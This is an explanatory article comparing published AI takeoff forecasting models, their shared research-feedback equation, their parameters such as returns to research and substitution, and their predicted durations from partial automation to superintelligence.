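# Why AI takeoff models disagree: how their parameters are set and what this does to predicted takeoff duration

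## The feedback loop and the parameters that takeoff models share

An AI takeoff model simulates how quickly AI improves once AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Its main output is takeoff duration, the calendar time between two capability milestones, such as the time from the full automation of coding to the arrival of AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters have published several such models since 2023. Most use the same framework from the economics of research and development, but their simulated takeoffs range from months to many years. Much of the disagreement comes from the parameters, the numbers a modeller must supply before running the simulation.

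The main models are these:

- Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presented the Full Takeoff Model, which follows software, chips and spending from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them.
- Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described in *GATE* (2025) a model of the whole economy, in which a planner divides output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI.
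- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 takeoff forecast in April 2025, which starts from estimates of how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI help.
- The same group replaced it in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, set out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a single simulation that runs from today's AI through automated coding and automated research judgement to superintelligence.
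- Forethought, a research organisation, modelled progress from software alone, first in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and then, with a fuller simulation, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

### Effective compute and the loop

AI improves through more computation or better use of existing computation. Davidson combines the two into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is the AI performance that a given amount of physical computation yields, relative to a base year. In his example, one arithmetic operation used for training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a company that kept its chips and updated its methods would have ten times the effective compute. Epoch AI sets software efficiency to 1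 in 2025, the first year of its simulation, and defines the unit so that a developer should value doubling software efficiency exactly as much as doubling computation.

Better AI supplies more research labour, which finds improvements in algorithms and training methods. These improvements raise software efficiency, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones, and the cycle repeats. Forethought holds the quantity of chips constant to isolate this loop, and calls it a "software intelligence explosion" if progress keeps accelerating under these conditions. Davidson adds hardware research and growth in spending. In GATE, automation raises economic output, which pays for more chips and more research.

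A single multiplier is convenient but loses information. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and so misses how an improvement may be worth more at one scale of computation than at another. Two models can also use the same equation and the same letter S but measure S in different units. Forethought counts software as having doubled when the change helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. An improvement that makes each copy smarter therefore has to be converted into extra copies, and Forethought judges that a doubling of training efficiency is worth more than one doubling on this scale.

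### The law of motion

Most of the models rest on one equation for the growth of software efficiency:

g = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, R is research input, and θ is a constant set so that the equation matches the growth rate observed at the start of the simulation. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to explain productivity growth, and later economists adapted it to particular technologies. In some of the models, both sides are multiplied by S, so the equation gives the absolute change in S and the exponent on S is 1 − β instead of −β.

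The exponent λ sets the size of the parallel penalty, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If research input stays the same, each doubling of S divides its growth rate by 2^β, so the growth rate halves at every doubling when β is 1. *GATE* allows β to be positive, which means that earlier discoveries make new ones harder to find, or negative, which means that they make new ones easier to find. Forethought restricts β to positive values.

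The two exponents combine into the returns to research, r = λ/β. Suppose research input R grows at a steady rate. Software efficiency S can then settle into steady growth only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in S^(−β), which requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of S. The growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R is therefore λ/β, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The usual definition of r uses *cumulative* research input, but this makes no difference under steady exponential growth, because the running total grows at the same rate as the yearly amount.

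### Why the threshold lies at r = 1

So far research input has come from outside the equation. Once AI does all the research, if the number of chips stays constant, research input is proportional to software efficiency, S, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Replacing R with S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it stays exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

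Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers. Two AIs now share the work, so it takes three months. The third needs 18 papers from four AIs and takes four and a half months. Progress slows even though the research workforce doubles every time.

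If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The durations add up to eight months, when the equation gives infinite efficiency. No one takes that literally, and the simulations add a ceiling on software efficiency or some other limit. In the law of motion, r is about 0.63 for the fizzle and about 1.7 for the explosion (own calculation).

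The toy model has no parallel penalty (λ = 1), and adding one lengthens the predicted takeoff. If r stays at 1.7 and the first doubling still takes two months, but λ falls to 0.5 and β falls in proportion, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 75%, and the total rises from eight months to about fifteen (own calculation). The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ, so two modellers who agree on r can still publish quite different durations. In a fizzle, a low λ makes progress slow down more gradually.

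### Adding experiments: the labour share α

AI researchers need computation to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion that computation does not grow. Forethought therefore splits research input into cognitive labour L and compute for experiments C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

The exponent α is labour's share, a number between 0 and 1. (Forethought's version also carries constants that only set the scale.) With C fixed and L proportional to S, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λα − β), each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last, and the returns to research become

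r = λα/β

Labour's share can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. If the share is one half in the exploding toy model, r drops from 1.7 to about 0.85, and each doubling takes 6% longer than the one before it (own calculation). But Forethought defines its r, which it writes r_cog, by how software responds to *cognitive* input, so an estimate based on counts of researchers already includes α, and multiplying by α again would count it twice.

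The AI Futures Project instead places the main feedback in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. In its model, research effort is the product of research taste and experiment throughput. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a "taste-only singularity", in which doublings get shorter through better taste alone, without more chips or further gains in coding. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. If m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β), and m/β plays the same role as r in the other models (own calculation). The parallel penalty in this model applies to coding labour but not to taste.

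### The substitution parameter ρ

Forethought's formula for research input is a special case. The general one, which economists call the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, is

R = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, L^α × C^(1 − α). The more negative ρ becomes, the more the scarce input limits output, and in the limit the scarce input alone determines output.

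How much extra labour raises research input depends heavily on the sign of ρ. If labour and compute start at one unit each, with weights of one half, multiplying labour by 100 raises research input tenfold in the Cobb-Douglas case (ρ = 0), but only by a factor of 1.98 at ρ = −1 (own calculation). Further increases in labour would raise input without limit in the Cobb-Douglas case, but could never push it past 2 at ρ = −1. A negative ρ also means that r falls as labour grows. At ρ = −1, a tenfold increase in labour cuts the effective labour share from 0.5 to 0.09, and r falls in the same proportion (own calculation). With chips held constant, a software-only acceleration driven by more labour therefore cannot last under a negative ρ, whatever r was at the start. Forethought rightly flags its choice of ρ = 0 as an important assumption.

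The same formula also combines *tasks*, and so determines how much partial automation raises output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* centres on three production functions of this type, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. If AI automates half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done on each of those tasks and so doubles total output. If AI labour on the automated half is abundant, output rises further, by an amount that depends on ρ. According to Davidson, automating a fraction x of the tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 + 1/(−ρ), which is a factor of four when half the tasks are automated and ρ is −1.

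*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes the extreme case of no substitution between tasks, where the factor is exactly 1/(1 − x). It keeps Cobb-Douglas for substitution between labour and compute. The "substitution parameter" of a takeoff model can therefore refer to substitution between tasks or between labour and compute, and a modeller may choose very different values for the two.

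### The same quantities under different names

| Quantity | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | Forethought's simulation | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | software | S | S | S |
| Research input | labour, AI and experiment compute | I, in dollars | R, from labour L and compute C | research effort: taste × experiment throughput |
| Parallel penalty | "stepping on toes" parameter | λ | λ | λ, on coding labour only |
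| Ideas getting harder to find | part of the returns to software research | φ | β | β |
| Returns to research | doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research | r = λ/φ | r_cog = λα/β | m/β, from taste alone |
| Substitution parameter | rho | ρ, across labour tasks in the economy | 0, labour against compute | ρ_c across coding tasks; ρ_x for labour against compute |

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast has no column because its durations start from estimates of human research time. In GATE, Epoch AI measures research input in money to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and suggests that anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck should lower λ. With this simplification, r = 1 no longer separates fizzle from explosion, because research spending in GATE follows from the planner's decisions and does not rise in step with software efficiency.

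### Where the values come from

Calibrating a model means choosing values for its parameters, some of which come from fitting the equation to data. The constant θ is the simplest to fit because it only has to reproduce present growth. Forecasters can also estimate r by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of software efficiency, but the data are limited. For the estimate that Forethought relies on most, which comes from computer vision, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting how many different people had written papers that touched on both computer vision and deep learning. Steady growth rates can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, and the speed of an acceleration also depends on whether both are high or both are low. Forethought therefore chooses its parallel penalty separately.

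Other numbers come from earlier reports. Davidson fitted his returns to software research to a historical rate of software progress, which he took from Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors forecast and regarded as conservative. He calls the matching estimate of research spending shaky. *GATE* borrows Davidson's idea of an effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate all tasks to the amount needed to automate the first substantial share. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates of research returns. Agreement between two models on a parameter is therefore often weak evidence that the value is right, because the second modeller may have copied the first or used the same data.

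The remaining numbers are guesses, as the modellers acknowledge. Davidson calls his figures for how far a shortage of capital would hold back output and hardware research a "wild guess". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that data support only some of its values and that the rest come from intuition, while METR describes its own values as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. A single number often combines all three kinds of calibration. For its central value of r, Forethought borrowed the computer-vision estimate that Epoch AI had fitted, then adjusted it up and down several times, largely by judgement.

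## The published models and the intervals they predict

The five models differ in their parameter values, in what they simulate, and in the start and end points of the period they measure. Two cover the whole economy and three cover only AI research. Some end when AI can do all human cognitive work, while others continue to superintelligence. Their headline durations are usually not comparable because they measure different stretches of progress.

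There are also fewer independent builders than models. Davidson wrote his report at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for it, and some of the same people later worked on GATE. Davidson later co-wrote Forethought's simulation, and the AI Futures Project built the remaining two models.

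### Which loops each model contains

The Full Takeoff Model has the most feedback loops. Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up software research, hardware research and economic growth, and the extra output helps pay for larger training runs. Davidson also assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the wider economy, which shortens takeoff. He leaves out data and training environments, delays between building and deploying an AI system, and sudden jumps in capability.

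GATE also covers software, hardware, chip production and the economy. Its planner sets investment to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household. Including technical progress outside AI, which GATE omits, would raise its predicted growth further. But Epoch AI also raises predicted growth by assuming that AI software can replace human workers in every task, although many tasks would in practice need robots.

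Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, considered only software progress and assumed that training compute would not grow. For each gap between two milestones, they estimated the human research time required and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap. They then simulated how much calendar time the gap would take as the speed-up rose from the first value to the second.

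In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute grows, but the modellers project its path in advance, as they do for the human research staff. Better AI in the model therefore does not lead to better or more plentiful chips.

Forethought simulates only the software loop, from the point when AI has taken over all AI research. The scenario has no pauses for safety work, legal review or helping humans understand what is happening.

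| Model | AI does software research | AI does hardware research | Growth in compute | Wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | yes | yes | simulated | yes |
| GATE | only through budgets | only through budgets | chosen by the planner | yes |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | yes | no | none | no |
| AI Futures Model | yes | no | projected in advance | no |
| Forethought's simulation | yes | no | none | no |

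### Research as spending in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model measures research input in dollars. It starts with $5 billion a year for software research, roughly the pay of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and $100 billion a year for hardware research. After that, the model's planner sets both budgets. A dollar counts as the same research input whether it pays a human or runs AI researchers that do the same work for a thousandth of the cost.

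In GATE, AI can therefore speed up research only by raising economic output, which lets the planner spend more on research. In the other four models, AI does research itself, so progress can accelerate even if a company's budget stays the same.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, conclude that GATE rules out a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves rapidly without much change in economic growth. If such an explosion means that software efficiency rises by several orders of magnitude within a year, it can happen in GATE only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

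Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, objected that its assumptions effectively ignore superhuman performance, whether in speed or quality. When he ran the model, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. The objection is serious for forecasting a takeoff driven by AI systems that do research. It matters less for GATE's intended purpose, because Epoch AI built the model to study how automation changes investment and growth on the way to full automation.

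### From partial to full automation

Davidson's interval runs from when AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if organisations could profitably reorganise their work around the AI, and could do so within a year by making it a priority. They need not have done so yet, but the world must have enough chips to run AI in place of every human who does those tasks.

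Davidson estimates that AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output at the 20% mark. He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, while AI might already be transforming the economy at 50%.

Epoch AI ran the simulation on 10,000 random combinations of parameter values (a Monte Carlo analysis). The table gives the resulting durations in years for runs that reach full automation by 2100. It also gives Davidson's own beliefs, which he reached by adjusting the results by eye.

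| Percentile | Simulation: tasks in the economy | Simulation: research tasks | Davidson's belief: tasks in the economy | Davidson's belief: research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The research columns apply the same 20% and 100% thresholds to tasks in software and hardware research. Davidson expects AI to automate research more easily than the wider economy, but the research interval is longer because it starts earlier. In many of the simulations, AI can already do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the economy. The research interval therefore includes an early period in which AI has not yet sped up research very much.

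Davidson's adjustments barely move the median but widen the range. For tasks in the economy, the 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th in the simulations and about 67 times in his own beliefs (own calculation). He made the adjustments mainly because the model cannot represent some kinds of sudden progress around full automation, which would shorten takeoff, and because it leaves out delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

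*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the project's website, gives a median of 3.6 years for the same interval, with full automation in 2045, whereas the report gives 2.9 years and 2043. The difference is small compared with the spread between percentiles, but references to the model's median are ambiguous unless they name the source. Both medians also use old inputs. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data his model predicts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

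In Davidson's simulations, takeoff tends to be faster if full automation requires less effective compute. If it requires only 100 times as much as today's largest training run, then going from 20% to 100% automation must take less than a 100-fold increase. The largest training run would also still be using a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could achieve much of that increase by using more of them.

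None of these figures covers the period after full automation. Davidson separately guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would follow in less than a year. He reasons that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and that AI able to do all cognitive work would increase the research effort behind those gains more than tenfold. This estimate is much rougher than the simulation and was not his focus.

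GATE produces a path of automation and growth instead of a single takeoff duration. In the model, about 10% of all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, are automated at the start of 2025, a figure Epoch AI derived from the share of world output spent on running AI. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its median parameter values. Going from 10% to 100% therefore takes about nine years (own calculation), and going from 20%, which is closer to Davidson's starting threshold, takes less time. In its launch post for GATE, Epoch AI says more loosely that most tasks become automatable within two decades, even under conservative assumptions.

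Growth accelerates well before the end of this path. Potlogea and Ho found that the world economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that growth passes 30% a year between 50% and 70% automation. They also tried a version with three factors that slow growth: investors who doubt that full automation is possible, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot move to tasks that AI has not yet automated. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation.

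GATE is unreliable for predicting dates, though, as its builders acknowledge. With default settings, the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and the economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI does not present the results as its own forecasts, and warns that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. Training compute in GATE is useful mainly because it lets AI take over more human tasks. Once no tasks remain, the planner stops training, although a real developer might want AI that can do things no human can. GATE therefore can't be used to estimate the time from full automation to superintelligence.

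### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project starts the clock much closer to the centre of the feedback loop, when AI can do all the coding in an AI company. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, this milestone is the superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland then defined three further milestones:

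- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher in every part of AI research, again with 30 times the speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human at this work. Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at the company.
- Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best human professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

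The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, to match the accompanying fictional scenario. Its median dates are July 2027 for the superhuman researcher, November 2027 for the superintelligent researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence, so takeoff lasts about thirteen months in the median case. The scenario reaches superintelligence sooner, in December 2027.

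The short durations come from very large assumed speed-ups. The authors' median guesses for how long the three steps would take without AI help were 4, 19 and 95 years. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence is very wide, running from June 2027 to after 2100, or from three months to more than seventy years after the superhuman coder (own calculation). The median of thirteen months puts the chance of a takeoff within one year slightly below half. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch separately estimated the first step, and their combined median was 0.55 years, compared with the authors' 0.3.

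The AI Futures Model starts its interval at a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but need not be 30 times as fast or as numerous. This should arrive before a superhuman coder, so the interval starts earlier. The AI Futures Project calls the next milestone Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The interval again ends at superintelligence, defined similarly by the gap between the best and the median professional.

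With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, who worked on both models, the simulation gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three, so the median is longer than three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, which puts his median below three years. He adjusts the simulation's results mostly because the model leaves out some feedback loops. He thinks that AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

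Lifland expects unknown mistakes in the model to make real takeoff slower than predicted, but he thinks the feedback loops it leaves out matter more, so he adjusts its prediction towards faster takeoff. His co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a similar adjustment. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on when coding will be automated, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular parameters.

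The new model also gives less weight to extreme takeoff durations than the AI 2027 forecast. That forecast held compute constant, so if the software feedback loop died out, AI could remain short of superintelligence for decades. In the new model, compute keeps growing, so AI continues to improve after the loop weakens.

The AI Futures Project has since revised the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the time it takes to train a new AI system before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also clarified that their forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that their November update put much more weight on early dates, with a 35–65% chance of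 AI that dominates top experts arriving before 2028.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead substantially adjusts the simulation's results to reflect his own view. To allow for AI's effect on chip production, he capped the time from the Automated Coder to expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with a 25% chance of each in every simulated future. These caps alone guarantee at least a 50% chance of reaching expert-dominating AI within five years of the Automated Coder, whatever the simulation predicts (own calculation). He also gave each future a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that cannot run in parallel.

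### Progress compressed into a year

Forethought estimates how much AI progress happens in a fixed time, whereas the other modellers estimate how long a given amount of progress takes. The period starts when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. Forethought estimates a 57% chance that the software explosion that follows produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance that it produces at least ten years of progress in that time. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%.

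A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, when compute and software were both improving. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, and Forethought attributes half of the progress to software. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which software alone would take six years to produce at the recent pace. Because Forethought holds compute constant, any new chips a company installed during the year would add to the total.

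The simulation has no final milestone, but Forethought gives a rough guide to what these amounts of progress mean. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, came three years before the first version of ChatGPT. For a larger jump, Forethought cites Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, might let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and the median expert.

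This would comfortably exceed AI 2027's threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice the gap. Forethought gives a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of ten, so the chance of six must lie between the two (own calculation).

### One line of milestones

The table places all the intervals on one scale, from partial automation to superintelligence. The order is approximate, and milestones in the same row do not match exactly.

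| Milestone | Intervals that start here | Intervals that end here |
|---|---|---|
| AI has automated about 10% of all tasks | GATE: about nine years | |
| AI could automate 20% of research tasks | Full Takeoff Model, research tasks: median 4.3 years | |
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | Full Takeoff Model, headline: median 2.9 or 3.6 years | |
| AI can do all the coding at an AI company | AI 2027: median about thirteen months; AI Futures Model: 43% within three years; Forethought (roughly): 57% for three years of progress in one | |
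| AI can do all AI research | | Full Takeoff Model, research tasks |
| AI can do all cognitive tasks | Davidson's guess: under one year | Full Takeoff Model, headline; GATE, which also counts physical tasks |
| Superintelligence | | AI 2027; AI Futures Model; Davidson's guess |

Forethought's starting point is the hardest to place. Forethought puts it closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder, which is excellent at coding but lags behind in research taste. Its milestone is the full automation of AI research, which would suggest a later row, but its AI systems match average researchers, while AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher matches the best.

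Automated coding could also come before or after AI can do 20% of cognitive work in the economy. If AI companies automate their own work first, a takeoff measured from automated coding may start before Davidson's headline interval does. If the economy automates broadly before AI can do all coding, Davidson's headline interval includes a period that the AI Futures Project leaves out.

Models differ even in how they define the full automation of cognitive work. Davidson requires enough chips for AI to replace every human worker at once. The AI Futures Project requires an AI that can do 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but only enough chips to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project's milestone could therefore arrive earlier even if both models predicted the same AI progress.

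"Three years" means different things in different forecasts. Davidson's median of about three years covers a period that ends before superintelligence. Lifland gives a 60% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Forethought's three years are an amount of progress, which in its simulation most likely happens within a single calendar year. "One year" is Davidson's upper guess for the time from full automation to superintelligence, and also roughly the AI 2027 median for a period that starts earlier, at automated coding.

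Some of the apparent disagreement disappears when the forecasts are compared over more similar intervals. Davidson's three years end roughly where the last part of AI 2027's thirteen months begins. The two forecasts are similar for that last part. AI 2027's median dates put nine months between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence (own calculation), and Davidson expects less than a year between the full automation of cognitive work and superintelligence. Adding Davidson's two figures gives up to about four years from 20% automation to superintelligence (own calculation), but AI 2027 has no forecast for that whole interval.

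Three of the models also differ on the probability of nearly the same event, a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. The AI 2027 forecast gives 50%, by the definition of a median. The AI Futures Model gives 38%, measured from the same superhuman coder milestone, and Forethought's rough calculation for its own simulation gives about 20%. The AI Futures Model includes growth in compute, which the other two exclude, so its figure would be lower under the AI 2027 forecast's conditions.

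## Returns to research effort

The headline value of r, the returns to software research, is 1.25 in both the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, and 1.2 in Forethought's simulation. All three values are just above 1, the threshold at which AI that does its own research keeps speeding up. They are similar mostly by coincidence, because they measure returns to different inputs. The AI Futures Project instead publishes the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings. Under a common definition, the central values range from about 0.6 to about 2.1 (own calculation).

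### Software returns in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson compared the historical growth of software efficiency with the growth of research spending. He concluded that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

Davidson's result depends heavily on the rate of software improvement he used. Most measurements in specific domains showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. He chose the cautious Bio Anchors figure of 2.5 years, assuming that algorithms for training human-level AI improve more slowly than those for narrower tasks. Doubling every 2.5 years means growth of about 28% a year, so returns (r) of 1.25 imply that research spending was growing by about 22% a year. With the same spending growth and a doubling time of one to two years, r would be between 1.6 and 3.1 (own calculation).

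Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, objected to this choice when the report came out. He preferred 2.5, twice Davidson's value, because it fits the empirical evidence better. A value of 2.5 corresponds to software doubling every 15 months (own calculation), which is well inside the measured range.

Kokotajlo is right about the measurements, but his correction depends on Davidson's uncertain estimate of spending growth. Because r compares software progress with growth in research effort, faster progress raises it only if effort was not also growing faster than Davidson thought. In Epoch AI's data on computer vision, training efficiency doubled every nine months, more than three times as fast as Davidson assumed for software. But the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months, also about three times as fast as his estimate for spending, so the resulting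 r is 1.4 (own calculation from the published ratio). Davidson says that a more aggressive assumption about software progress would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and make takeoff faster.

### Two versions of the returns in GATE

Epoch AI also chose 1.25 for GATE, but on different evidence. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated returns for several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* summarises their results as "on the order of 1.25", and Epoch AI's online documentation gives their range as 0.5 to 3. The documentation also cites a range of 0.8 to 5 from Davidson's report, with a geometric mean of 2, but does not explain why the default is so much lower than that mean. It labels Davidson's range as an estimate for hardware, which must be a slip, since the calculation it describes uses algorithmic efficiency and software research.

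For the parallel exponent λ, Epoch AI started from 0.4, which Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish, the case with by far the best data. GATE measures research in dollars, and doubling the budget does not buy twice as much research labour, so Epoch AI multiplied 0.4 by a price factor of 0.35 to get 0.14. Doubling the budget then buys about 27% more labour and speeds up software progress by only 10% (own calculation). GATE keeps the price factor fixed throughout the simulation, which is questionable once AI can do research, because a company could then add research labour by renting more chips, without bidding up researchers' pay.

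The documentation also gives 0.25 as the lower value for λ, which would exclude the default of 0.14. Judging from the paper, 0.25 is the value before the price factor is applied. Epoch AI multiplied it by a low price factor, also 0.25, to get the true lower bound of 0.0625. The paper's hardware parameters have this range, from 0.0625 to 1, with a default of 0.14. Its software parameters swap two of these values, giving 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the lower bound. Epoch AI used 0.14 when it fitted the constant θ to present growth, so 0.14 is the real default (own calculation).

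A more important discrepancy concerns the second exponent, φ, which measures how much harder improvements become to find. The paper calculates φ as 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. But 0.4 is the value of λ before the price factor is applied, and the growth equation uses the value after it, 0.14. The returns in the equation are therefore 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, not 1.25 (own calculation). The online documentation instead lists λ/φ as 1.25 and λ as 0.14, which would require φ to be 0.11.

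The two documents therefore describe different models. In the paper, 1.25 is the return to research labour, and a dollar buys less progress because labour becomes more expensive, whereas in the documentation 1.25 is the return to dollars. The paper's version fits the evidence better, since Erdil and colleagues' estimate of λ for Stockfish is for human labour. Anyone who cites GATE's software returns should say which version they mean, because Epoch AI lists the returns to research among the parameters that most affect the model's results.

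### Forethought's chain of adjustments

Forethought needs a value of r that includes every way better software helps AI research when the number of chips has stopped growing. Nobody has measured this value.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain why the data fall short. They distinguish efficiency improvements, which let AI do the same work with less computation, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do old things better. Researchers can measure efficiency by holding performance constant. OpenAI found, for example, that running an image recognition algorithm in 2017 took one eighteenth of the computation that an equally good one took in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Capability improvements have no comparable measure. For example, it is hard to quantify how much better ChatGPT was at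 holding a useful conversation than the GPT-3.5 model it came from.

Forethought therefore starts from a measurement of efficiency and adjusts it five times:

1. The starting value is 1.4. In Epoch AI's computer-vision data, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers.
2. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 to account for capabilities. A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a better model, which helps research more than extra copies of the old one would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought puts more weight on the experiments and chooses 2.
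3. It raises 2.8 to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that helps the model use tools. The multiplier of 1.45 is a judgement, with no measurement behind it.
4. It lowers 4 to 3 because compute for experiments will no longer grow. The cut is small because Forethought thinks the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and growing compute never made it possible to run more of those. The size of this cut is also a judgement.
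5. It lowers 3 to 1.7 because the scale of hardware will no longer grow. In the past, each larger generation of hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy improvements that worked only at the new scale. OpenAI's estimate of training efficiency excludes these gains by holding the level of performance fixed, and has a doubling time of 16 months where Epoch AI's has nine. Forethought multiplies r by 9/16. Both doubling times are measurements, but attributing the whole difference to hardware scale is a judgement.
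6. It lowers 1.7 to 1.2 because improvements will be harder to find by the time AI takes over research. Forethought assumes that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude, that r falls by an equal amount with each of them, and that software will have advanced by three by 2030. The pace of progress comes from data. The distance to the limit and the steady decline are guesses.

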